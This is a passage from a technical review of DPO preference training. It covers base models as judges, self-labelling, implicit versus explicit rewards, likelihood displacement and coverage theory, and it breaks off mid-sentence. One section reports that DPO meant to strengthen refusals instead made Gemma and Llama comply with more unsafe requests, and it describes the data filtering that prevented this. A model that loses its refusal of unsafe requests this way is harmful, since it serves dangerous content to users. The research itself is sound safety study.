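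| Llama-3-8B | 53.5 → 59.6 | 54.4 → 73.9 | 77.2 → 55.0 | 62.5 → 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 → 61.3 | 68.7 → 70.9 | 98.0 → 96.2 | 54.6 → 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.2 → 60.9 | 81.3 → 80.6 | 24.6 → 46.3 | 59.3 → 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 → 78.3 | 85.8 → 83.1 | 68.5 → 56.2 | 85.1 → 93.2 |
| Skywork, 8B (explicit reward model) | 80.2 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

Garg and colleagues found that all six models judged chat and safety better after instruction tuning. But both Qwen models became slightly worse at judging code, and three of the six models became worse at judging maths, so the paper's conclusion that instruction-tuned models consistently judge better than base models does not hold for those two categories. The base models were close to chance on chat, the category most like an ordinary preference dataset, but some of them judged code fairly well.

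Accuracy far below 50 per cent also shows that a model distinguishes the two answers, but by some feature more common in the wrong one. Reversing every verdict of the base Llama-3.2-1B on maths, for example, would make it right 76.5 per cent of the time. Similarly, base Llama-3-8B chose correctly in only 25 per cent of the pairs about refusing dangerous requests, compared with 91 per cent for its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning may have changed how the model uses "Yes" as much as the information it holds.

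The very high maths scores are also suspect. With the same method, base Llama-3.2-3B scored 98.2 per cent on RewardBench's maths pairs but only 46.4 per cent on RM-Bench's, and base Mistral-7B dropped from 98.0 to 48.2 per cent. Neither model can reliably recognise correct maths, so both were probably responding to some superficial difference between the answers in RewardBench.

The test can't give one definite figure for how well a base model judges, because results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Garg and colleagues chose the wording for each category by testing candidates on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 50 RewardBench examples, which may have favoured instruction-tuned models. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions meant for other categories, its maths accuracy fell from 56.2 to 21.5 per cent. When they instead asked models to write out a score of up to 5, Mistral-7B-Instruct's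 average accuracy dropped from 78.1 to 17.4 per cent. Models often gave both responses the same score, which counted as an error. Base models did so badly at this that Garg and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

### Outside labels and self-labelling

Whether a model's poor judgement of responses harms DPO depends on where the preference labels come from. In ordinary DPO, a human or another model decides which response is better, and the loss uses that decision directly, so the model in training never has to judge the pair. Tulu 2 could therefore learn a fairly accurate implicit reward from the labels, even though it ranked most validation pairs wrongly at the start.

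When the model labels its own pairs, its judgement determines the direction of training. Let $g$ be the first update from a correctly labelled pair. All pairs have equal weight at that stage, and swapping the two labels reverses the update exactly. If each label is correct with probability $q$, the average update is

$$q\,g+(1-q)(-g)=(2q-1)\,g.$$

At 70 per cent accuracy, the average update has 40 per cent of its full strength. At 50 per cent the average update is zero, and below that it moves the model in the wrong direction. The same formula applies to errors in outside labels. The formula assumes random errors, but a model's errors often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and DPO then learns that pattern.

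*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the simplest kind of self-labelling, in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Putting that reward into DPO's closed-form solution gives a new policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$. If two responses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, one round with $\beta=1$ changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and one round with $\beta=0.1$ changes them to 0.99 and 0.01. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually its best one, but when the likelier answer is wrong, the model becomes even more likely to give it.

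Garg and colleagues compared self-labels with outside labels directly. They sampled four responses to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, took the highest- and lowest-rated as a pair, and ran DPO. Their starting models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B after SFT. The averages below cover five benchmarks, including AlpacaEval:

| Source of labels | Mistral: average | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Llama: average | Llama: AlpacaEval |
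|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 50.8 | 68.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| The model's written scores | 48.0 | 69.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| The model's "Yes" probabilities | 54.4 | 78.2 | 13.2 | 2.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 53.1 | 77.4 | 14.9 | 7.2 |

For both Mistral and the smaller Llama model, labels from written scores lowered the average, while labels from "Yes" probabilities raised it. Mistral did about as well with its own "Yes" labels as with the reward model's. The Llama model gained more from outside labels, especially on AlpacaEval. Each result comes from a single run with at most 500 questions per benchmark, so gaps of one or two points may be noise. The paper also gives Mistral's average before DPO as 53.5, but Mistral's five scores average 50.8.

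Other experiments show the risk of asking a model to label its own pairs. In *CREAM* (2024), an SFT version of Llama-3 was trained on its own prompted judgements. After one round, its scores had fallen on four of five reasoning tasks, for example from 86.4 to 80.4 per cent on OpenBookQA. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that training on similar labels raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 10 per cent but did not raise the length-adjusted one. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to write longer answers.

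Repeating the process brings further problems. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) found that a model's judging and answers both improved over successive rounds, but predicted that the gains would level off. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports one reason they might. As Llama3.1-8B improved, its best and worst responses became more alike. Within a few rounds, the gap between their scores had shrunk to about a ninth of its original size, so the pairs gave DPO little to learn from.

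### Reusing the reward from an earlier round of DPO

A model that has already been through DPO can also label pairs with its implicit reward, which is no longer zero. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this reward in a method called DICE, described in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They started with Zephyr-7B-β and a version of Llama-3-8B, both of which had gone through SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback.

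In each round, the current policy generates 16 responses to every prompt. DICE scores them by implicit reward, which compares the current policy with the one from the previous round, and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In the first round, that previous policy is the SFT model used as the reference in the original DPO training. DICE then mixes the new pairs with some of the original UltraFeedback pairs and runs DPO again, with the current policy as both starting model and reference.

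The raw implicit reward strongly favours long answers. In the first round of the Zephyr experiment, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character and sets it so that the average difference is close to zero. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one and two rounds:

| Method | Zephyr-7B-β | Llama-3-8B after DPO |
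|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4%, then 5.0% | 20.2%, then 21.0% |
| Labels from the model's written scores | 15.4%, then 14.1% | 20.3%, then 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0%, then 20.7% | 25.1%, then 27.6% |

Much of the gain comes from the length penalty. When Zephyr trained for one round on only its own new pairs, it reached 13.3 per cent without the penalty, 18.9 per cent with it, and 14.4 per cent with the penalty doubled. Including the original pairs also helped, and an equal mix of old and new pairs gave the best results over two rounds.

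The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs. An explicit reward model trained on the same data matched it on 62.4 per cent, and another trained on 555,000 pairs matched it on 65.6 per cent. The comparison favours the implicit reward because DICE built the 500 pairs from the responses that this reward, after length correction, rated highest and lowest. The implicit reward would probably have matched GPT-4o less often on pairs chosen at random.

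Chen, Liu and colleagues warn that a badly trained implicit reward could make the process collapse, and they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. DICE also can't start from a model that has had no DPO. Its labels come from what the model learned from outside judgements in its first round of DPO, so its success doesn't show that the base model could already judge responses well. How well such a learned reward generalises to new responses depends partly on the model's hidden representations.

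### Whether better judges gain more from DPO

A limited literature search found no study that measured how well several models judge responses before DPO and then related those scores to the models' gains from DPO on the same outside labels. *Mind the Gap* (2024) does part of this by estimating how much models could improve on school maths problems by using their own checks to select answers. For one kind of check, it estimated a 7.5 per cent gain for Qwen-1.5-7B and a 6.1 per cent loss for the 14B version. These estimates are for selecting answers, so they do not show how much either model would gain from DPO.

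In Garg and colleagues' experiments with Mistral, a labelling method with 78.1 per cent accuracy on RewardBench improved the model, while one with 17.4 per cent accuracy lowered its average score. Both runs started from the same model and only the labels changed, so the comparison shows that DPO needs good labels, but not whether a model that judges well learns more from labels that someone else supplies.

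## How hidden representations shape what DPO learns

Even with good labels from outside, DPO is useful only if what the model learns from its training pairs carries over to responses it hasn't seen. One version of the reward-model claim therefore requires only that the starting model can learn a reward that generalises. Researchers have tested this by comparing DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model built from the same language model, and found that the implicit reward depends much more on the exact words of the training responses. Even when its implicit reward is accurate, the model may be unable to write a good answer.

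### How a representation becomes a reward

To compute next-token probabilities, a language model first turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the representation into a logit for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of its row with the hidden representation, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

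An explicit reward model keeps the first stage and replaces the second. Write $h(x,y)$ for the hidden representation of a prompt followed by a complete response. A single learned list of numbers, $u$, takes the place of the unembedding matrix, and the reward is

$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y).$$

DPO's implicit reward depends on both the hidden representations and the unembedding matrix. It is a log-ratio of response probabilities, which the model computes by applying the unembedding matrix to a hidden representation for every token of the response.

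*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* had already found in 2024 that this difference matters. It compared the two kinds of reward on three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the two rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in over 90 per cent. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

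The implicit reward, the weaker of the two, also produced a weaker model when used to label new training pairs. After ordinary DPO, Gemma-2B had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.09 per cent on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised this to 13.86 per cent with labels from the explicit reward, but only to 11.13 per cent with labels from the implicit reward.

### What one update does to other responses

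In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by working out how training on one pair changes the reward of a response outside the training data. Their analysis assumes that training changes only $u$ or the unembedding matrix, not the hidden representations. Real DPO changes the representations too, so they checked the predictions in experiments that trained every parameter.

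For the explicit reward, the calculation is short. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $w$ the gradient weight on the pair. One step adds $\eta w\,[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)]$ to $u$, so the reward of a new response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta r(x',y')=\eta w\;h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big].$$

This formula depends on the new response only through its representation. If "certainly" and "yes" have similar representations as answers to a question, training the model to prefer "yes" also raises the reward of "certainly", even if "certainly" never appears in the data.

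The implicit reward works differently because tokens compete for probability. To raise the log-probability of a token $v$ after some text, training adds a multiple of that text's representation $h$ to $v$'s row of the unembedding matrix. It also subtracts a multiple of $h$ from every row, in proportion to the token's current probability. Now consider another token $v'$ after another text, with representation $h'$. Its log-probability changes in proportion to $c\,(h\cdot h')$, where

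$$c=\mathbb{1}[v=v']-\pi(v'\mid h)-\pi(v\mid h')+\sum_b \pi(b\mid h)\,\pi(b\mid h').$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after both texts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and one other word 0.1. The final sum is then 0.42. If training raises "yes", the coefficient for "yes" is $1-0.5-0.5+0.42=0.42$, but for "certainly" it is $0-0.4-0.5+0.42=-0.48$. The more similar the representations of the two texts are, the more the update lowers "certainly", which works against generalisation. The coefficient is this negative because "certainly" was a likely alternative.

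For whole responses, the change in reward is the sum of such terms over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the preferred one, minus the same sum for the rejected response. Some terms help and others hurt, depending on which tokens the responses share.

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for responses one token long. Training adds a multiple of $h$ to the preferred token's row and subtracts it from the rejected token's row. Everything else cancels, so the rows of tokens that appear in no training response never change. For any two such tokens, the implicit rewards therefore stay tied, and accuracy stays at 50 per cent because a tie counts as half correct. This holds however well the starting model's representations reflect meaning.

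An explicit reward model can do better on the same unseen tokens. Consider the smallest $u$ that scores every preferred training response at least 1 point above its rejected counterpart. With enough training, the explicit reward model correctly ranks every pair that this $u$ does. How well it generalises therefore depends on how the starting model arranges its representations.

### A test with reworded answers

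To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, and the rejected ones disagreed. They started from two base models, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit reward still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2 per cent. Results varied little between models and random seeds, so instruction tuning did not prevent the failure.

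An accuracy of 2 per cent is far below chance, and the wording of the test responses may explain why. In training, half of the rejected responses began with "My judgement", while the preferred ones began with "A truthful reply" or "In my view". DPO had therefore trained the model not to open its answer with "My", but the reworded preferred responses in the test all began with "My response". The failure still comes from reliance on tokens, but other paraphrases could have given an accuracy closer to 50 per cent.

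Razin and colleagues also tested the representations before any training. The ideal $u$, calculated from the original responses, ranked the reworded pairs correctly in all cases for the instruction-tuned models and in roughly 97 per cent for the base models. Telling agreement from disagreement is easy, but for that task the base models' representations already contained nearly all the information needed for a good reward. DPO could not use this information because of how it computes the reward.

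### Paraphrase, translation and changes of subject

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

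| Test pairs | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on maths: explicit | Trained on maths: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
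| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward on the original test pairs and on all three reworded versions. On the original and paraphrased pairs, it was more accurate in every comparison between rewards built from the same model. Both rewards fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, so a worse fit to the training data does not explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy.

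However, the chat results don't show that rewording harms the implicit reward more than the explicit one. Each reward scored between 6 and 7 points lower on paraphrased pairs. On translated pairs, the explicit reward scored 9 to 11 points lower and the implicit one only about 3 points lower. The implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind on ordinary test pairs, and rewording either preserved or narrowed that gap. Razin and colleagues reply that even ordinary test pairs are partly a test of rewording, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. That is reasonable, but it makes the chat experiment a less direct test of their explanation.

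After training on RewardMATH, the explicit reward scored 98.8 per cent on RewardBench's maths pairs and the implicit reward scored 51.5 per cent. But some weak base models also scored 98 per cent on these pairs when Garg and colleagues asked them for a verdict, probably because the answers differ in some superficial way. The explicit reward may have learned to detect that difference instead of learning to judge mathematics.

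On new subjects, the implicit reward often matched or beat the explicit reward. It was ahead on code whichever dataset it had trained on. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open, but a plausible reason is that two versions of a program can differ by only a few tokens, so sensitivity to particular tokens helps. In the 2024 comparison, the explicit reward was ahead on nearly all the other datasets, but these contained chat, summaries and answers to questions, not mathematics or code.

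Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap with the explicit reward for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a better reference model is unlikely to close it. Averaging the representations of all the tokens in a response, instead of using only the last token's, didn't remove the explicit reward's advantage either.

Razin and colleagues also trained the same six models to give "Yes" or "No" verdicts like those Garg and colleagues had used as a reward. After training on chat, this reward scored 71.4 per cent on ordinary test pairs and 66.6 per cent on the reworded versions, close to the explicit reward. Like DPO, it uses the unembedding matrix, but it scores every response by the probability of the same token. The implicit reward's weakness therefore comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words.

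### Recognising good answers without writing them

Another explanation for the weakness is that DPO has a harder task, because it trains a model that must write good answers as well as recognise them, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop study, argues this, and adds that fitting DPO's objective well requires a larger model and that the many rare tokens in a vocabulary make learning inefficient.

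It proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns logits into log-probabilities, when computing the reward. This fits well with the analysis by Razin and colleagues. With fixed representations, removing that step leaves only the first term of $c$, which is 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others. An update on "yes" would then no longer lower "certainly", but it wouldn't raise it either, so the reward would still depend on shared tokens.

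Razin and colleagues reject the argument about difficulty. They prove that an implicit reward can separate right from wrong answers perfectly even if the model almost never produces a right one. Take any task with correct and incorrect responses, and suppose the reward should be higher by $\delta$ for the correct ones. Start from the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the others alone, and divide everything by the new total, $Z(x)$. The implicit reward of each response is then

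$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\delta-\beta\log Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\ -\beta\log Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

Every correct response has a reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Because $Z(x)$ is greater than 1, the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this upper bound is about 2.7. A reference model that answers correctly once in a million attempts would become a policy that does so fewer than three times in a million, even though its reward accuracy would be 100 per cent.

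This policy is the same kind of reweighted reference that DPO's closed-form solution gives. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find one. For a large margin and a small $\beta$, the factor is also so large that the limit rules out little. The researchers therefore tested whether the same thing happens in practice, using a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

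A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route means confirming that each step follows an existing edge. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle is much harder, and computer scientists believe that no method is fast for all graphs. Each prompt in the experiment described a graph with ten points and at least one such cycle. Both responses listed the points in some order, but only the preferred response's order formed a cycle.

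Razin and colleagues built both rewards from Pythia-1B, a base model, and trained them on 1,000 pairs. They then tested them on 200 new pairs and asked the model with the implicit reward to produce a cycle for every graph:

| Measure | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

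The model with the implicit reward ranked unseen pairs almost perfectly, slightly better than the explicit reward model, but it never wrote a correct cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on. Changing the graph size, number of edges, learning rate or $\beta$ gave similar results.

The score of zero does not rule out a small improvement in generation. Ten points have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a single cycle accounts for only 20 of them, since it can start at any point and run in either direction. The researchers sampled one answer per graph, so even a model that wrote valid orders at random would probably have scored zero. The result does show that the model could recognise cycles without first learning to generate them reliably.

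A base model learned a reward that held for new prompts and responses, but DPO still didn't make it produce good answers. This is strong evidence that learning such a reward isn't sufficient. The model evidently also needs coverage, which means it must already give good responses enough probability for reweighting to matter.

Despite this result, the workshop study's point about model size may still hold in tasks where DPO cannot fit the training data, which was not the case here. Razin and colleagues also accept that the difficulty of generation could help explain why models trained with DPO sometimes write worse answers than those trained with RLHF. They deny only that it explains the implicit reward's lower accuracy.

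### Why preferred responses lose probability

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that preferred responses become more likely. DPO can lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability goes to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

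They produced it in about the simplest setting possible. They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B one pass of SFT on single-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected word. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Starting model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
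| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

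Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could therefore make it say "Yes". Base models that had not gone through the SFT stage behaved similarly, so SFT was not the cause.

The geometry of the unembedding matrix explains this. Unlike the analysis of rewards above, this analysis allows the hidden representations to change. To widen the gap between the logits of the preferred and rejected words, training moves the prompt's hidden representation in the direction of the preferred word's row of the matrix minus the rejected word's row. This also raises the logit of any other word whose row points in that direction.

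Suppose representations have only two entries, and the row for "No" is $(-2,1)$, for "Never" $(-3,0)$ and for "Yes" $(2,0)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1,1)$. Adding it to the representation changes the logit of "No" by $-1$, of "Never" by $-3$ and of "Yes" by $+2$. If their probabilities were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, they become about 0.09, 0.002 and 0.91. "No" was 6 times as likely as "Never" and is now 44 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the model now answers "Yes" about nine times in ten. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting their rows removed most of what they had in common and left a direction that favoured the opposite answer.

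This example leaves out the simultaneous changes to the rows themselves, which can raise the preferred word's probability again. The proof includes both effects and shows that this probability tends to fall more when the preferred word's row is more closely aligned with the rejected word's row.

For longer responses, the hidden representations matter too. An update that lowers the rejected response can spill over to the preferred response if the model passes through similar representations while reading them. The preferred response also receives a push upwards from its own part of the update. Razin, Malladi and colleagues compare these two effects in a score called CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the representations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

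$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

With $H_w=(3,1)$ and $H_l=(4,1)$, the score is $13-10=3$, so the theory predicts more displacement. With $H_l=(1,3)$, the score is $6-10=-4$, and the preferred response is more likely to gain probability. The exact theory gives each pair of tokens its own coefficient, but most coefficients were positive in the models examined, so the score sets them all to 1.

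Response length also affects the score, because nearly all the inner products between representations are positive (more than 99 per cent for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). A longer rejected response adds more positive terms to $H_w\cdot H_l$, which raises the score. Displacement is therefore more likely when the preferred response is shorter than the rejected one.

To test the score, the researchers calculated it for every pair in UltraFeedback. They chose five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, training on groups with higher scores lowered the probability of preferred responses more, while training on the group with the lowest scores raised it. Two simpler measures failed to predict the falls: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the final representations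 alone.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the same falls by an imbalance in DPO's gradients. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that the gradient for the rejected response is $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ times as large as the gradient for the preferred one. As the rejected response becomes rare, its gradient grows very large while the preferred response's gradient shrinks. DPO then mainly suppresses rejected responses, and they argue that preferred responses also become less likely because the two share tokens and patterns.

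The imbalance looks less important because training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. A parameter change moves a probability in proportion to its current size, so a rare response has a huge gradient but is barely sensitive to parameter changes. These two factors cancel, which is why DPO's gradient gives equal and opposite weight to the two log-probabilities. The remaining explanation is the overlap between the responses, which is close to what CHES measures.

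Yan and colleagues also trained a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The effects were mildest when the model initially found both the preferred and the rejected responses likely. This suggests that on-policy data, sampled from the model itself, should reduce displacement, but such data can also make displacement worse if the sampled responses are too alike.

### When training to refuse leads a model to comply

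Razin, Malladi and colleagues found such a case when they tried to make two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two answers to each of a set of prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set. An automatic judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model ranked them.

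Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70 per cent of prompts both answers were refusals. On these prompts, DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like the earlier training to prefer "No" to "Never". Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar falls on unseen prompts. The training never rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the result.

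The researchers then filtered the data with a version of CHES corrected for length. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall and made the models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either type alone caused the same failure.

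Combining the DPO loss with an ordinary SFT loss on the preferred responses also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A separate dataset, with answers from many models and labels from human raters, caused no displacement. DPO could therefore teach these models to refuse if the two answers in each pair differed enough. It is less clear that such strict filtering would suit ordinary instruction data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues did not test this, and they note that displacement may often be harmless there, since DPO has improved many general-purpose models.

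### Which results compare starting models

Most of these experiments hold the starting model fixed. The comparisons of explicit and implicit rewards change how the model computes the reward, while the CHES groups and the filtered refusals change the preference pairs. These experiments show how representations affect DPO within a given model, but not whether a base model with better representations would gain more from DPO.

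In the one-word experiments, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" by 0.22 for Gemma-2B, 0.69 for OLMo-1B and 0.96 for Llama-3-8B. The preference was the same, so the difference must come from the models or their training settings. General capability alone doesn't explain it, because Llama was the largest model and had the largest fall. In the refusal experiment, Llama's refusal rate fell by 41 points and Gemma's by 26, but this comparison is less useful because each model trained on answers it had written itself.

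A better test would be to calculate CHES for several base models on the same set of pairs, and check whether models with higher scores lose more probability on preferred responses. The scores would need rescaling first, because models differ in the typical size of their representations. Researchers would also have to judge the models' own answers, since displacement can be harmless.

The test suggested earlier for Mistral-7b and Mistral-7b-Instruct needs a similar addition. An explicit reward model built from the base version might judge unseen BeaverTails pairs well, but Razin, Lin and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward could still misjudge them. To tell whether the base model lacked useful representations or DPO failed to use them, researchers would have to measure both rewards in both models, including on reworded answers.

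## Whether the model can already produce good responses

DPO may do little for a model that almost never writes good responses, even if the model learns to recognise them. The base model in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment learned to recognise good responses but lacked coverage, which is the probability that a model or dataset gives to the responses of a good policy. Theorists have proved that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF, but experiments with deliberately weak training pairs show that the dataset doesn't have to contain the good responses.

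### Covering one policy or every policy

Coverage compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same response. Suppose a good policy $\pi^*$ gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.005. The ratio is 100, and someone sampling from the reference would need about 200 attempts, on average, to see that response once. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over all prompts and responses:

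$$C(\pi^*)=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A lower coefficient means better coverage. Single-policy coverage requires a low coefficient for only one good policy.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) analyses two stronger conditions. Global coverage applies the same limit to every possible policy, including those that produce nonsense. One possible policy always gives the reference's least likely response, so the global coefficient is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference. If the response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, the coefficient is $e^{400}$. Local coverage applies the limit only to policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference.

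| Condition | Policies that the reference must cover | Methods with a guarantee under it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | One good policy | Some pessimistic variants of DPO |
| Local coverage | Every policy within a chosen KL divergence | RLHF with bounded rewards |
| Global coverage | Every policy | Ordinary DPO |

A dataset's coverage is defined by the same ratios, but with the reference replaced by the distribution that produced the dataset's responses. Song and colleagues assume that the reference produced them, so the two kinds of coverage are the same. In practice they often differ. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including GPT-4, and a model trained on them may rarely write anything similar. The model may also write good responses that the dataset lacks.

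### What the DPO loss leaves undecided

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data only ever compare A with B, and A always wins. The reference gives A and B nearly half the probability each. The table compares two policies that DPO might reach:

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
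| Mostly A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.589 |
| Mostly C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.010 | 0.489 |

The policy that nearly always answers C has the lower loss at both settings, because DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is 100 to 1 for this policy and 9 to 1 for the other. The data contain no information about C, so it could be the best answer or the worst.

The problem remains when raters disagree. If 90 per cent of them prefer A to B and $\beta=1$, the ideal ratio of A's probability to B's is 9 to 1. A policy that gives A, B and a third response probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 achieves this ratio, but so does one that gives them 0.009, 0.001 and 0.99, and both policies have the same loss.

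RLHF handles C differently because it samples from the policy during training. If the policy starts answering C, the reward model scores those answers and the KL penalty applies to them. The "mostly C" policy diverges from the reference by 6.79 nats, compared with 0.37 for "mostly A". With $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF objective would favour "mostly C" only if its average reward were at least 0.64 higher. The penalty therefore protects against C only if the reward model doesn't badly overrate it.

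Whether DPO moves probability to C depends on how the network generalises. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes", which corresponds to C here, rose.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

Earlier counterexamples of this kind assumed unanimous preference labels, which imply an infinite reward difference under Bradley-Terry, or allowed DPO to make arbitrarily large errors. Song and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the true rewards are bounded and DPO learns them almost perfectly for every response the reference model can produce.

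Their reference gives all its probability to A and B. The ideal policy does too, since it only reweights the reference. Now suppose that DPO's implicit reward, after adding back the prompt's normalising constant, is too low by a small amount $\delta$ for both A and B. Each response then has $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its ideal probability, and the remainder must go to C:

$$\pi(C)=1-e^{-\delta/\beta}.$$

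An error of $\delta=0.1$ gives C 9.5 per cent of the probability when $\beta=1$ and 63 per cent when $\beta=0.1$. The reference never produces C, so the policy's KL divergence is infinite and its score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be very large instead of infinite.

Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is enough for DPO to succeed. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference's own responses, and let $J$ be the RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty. Then

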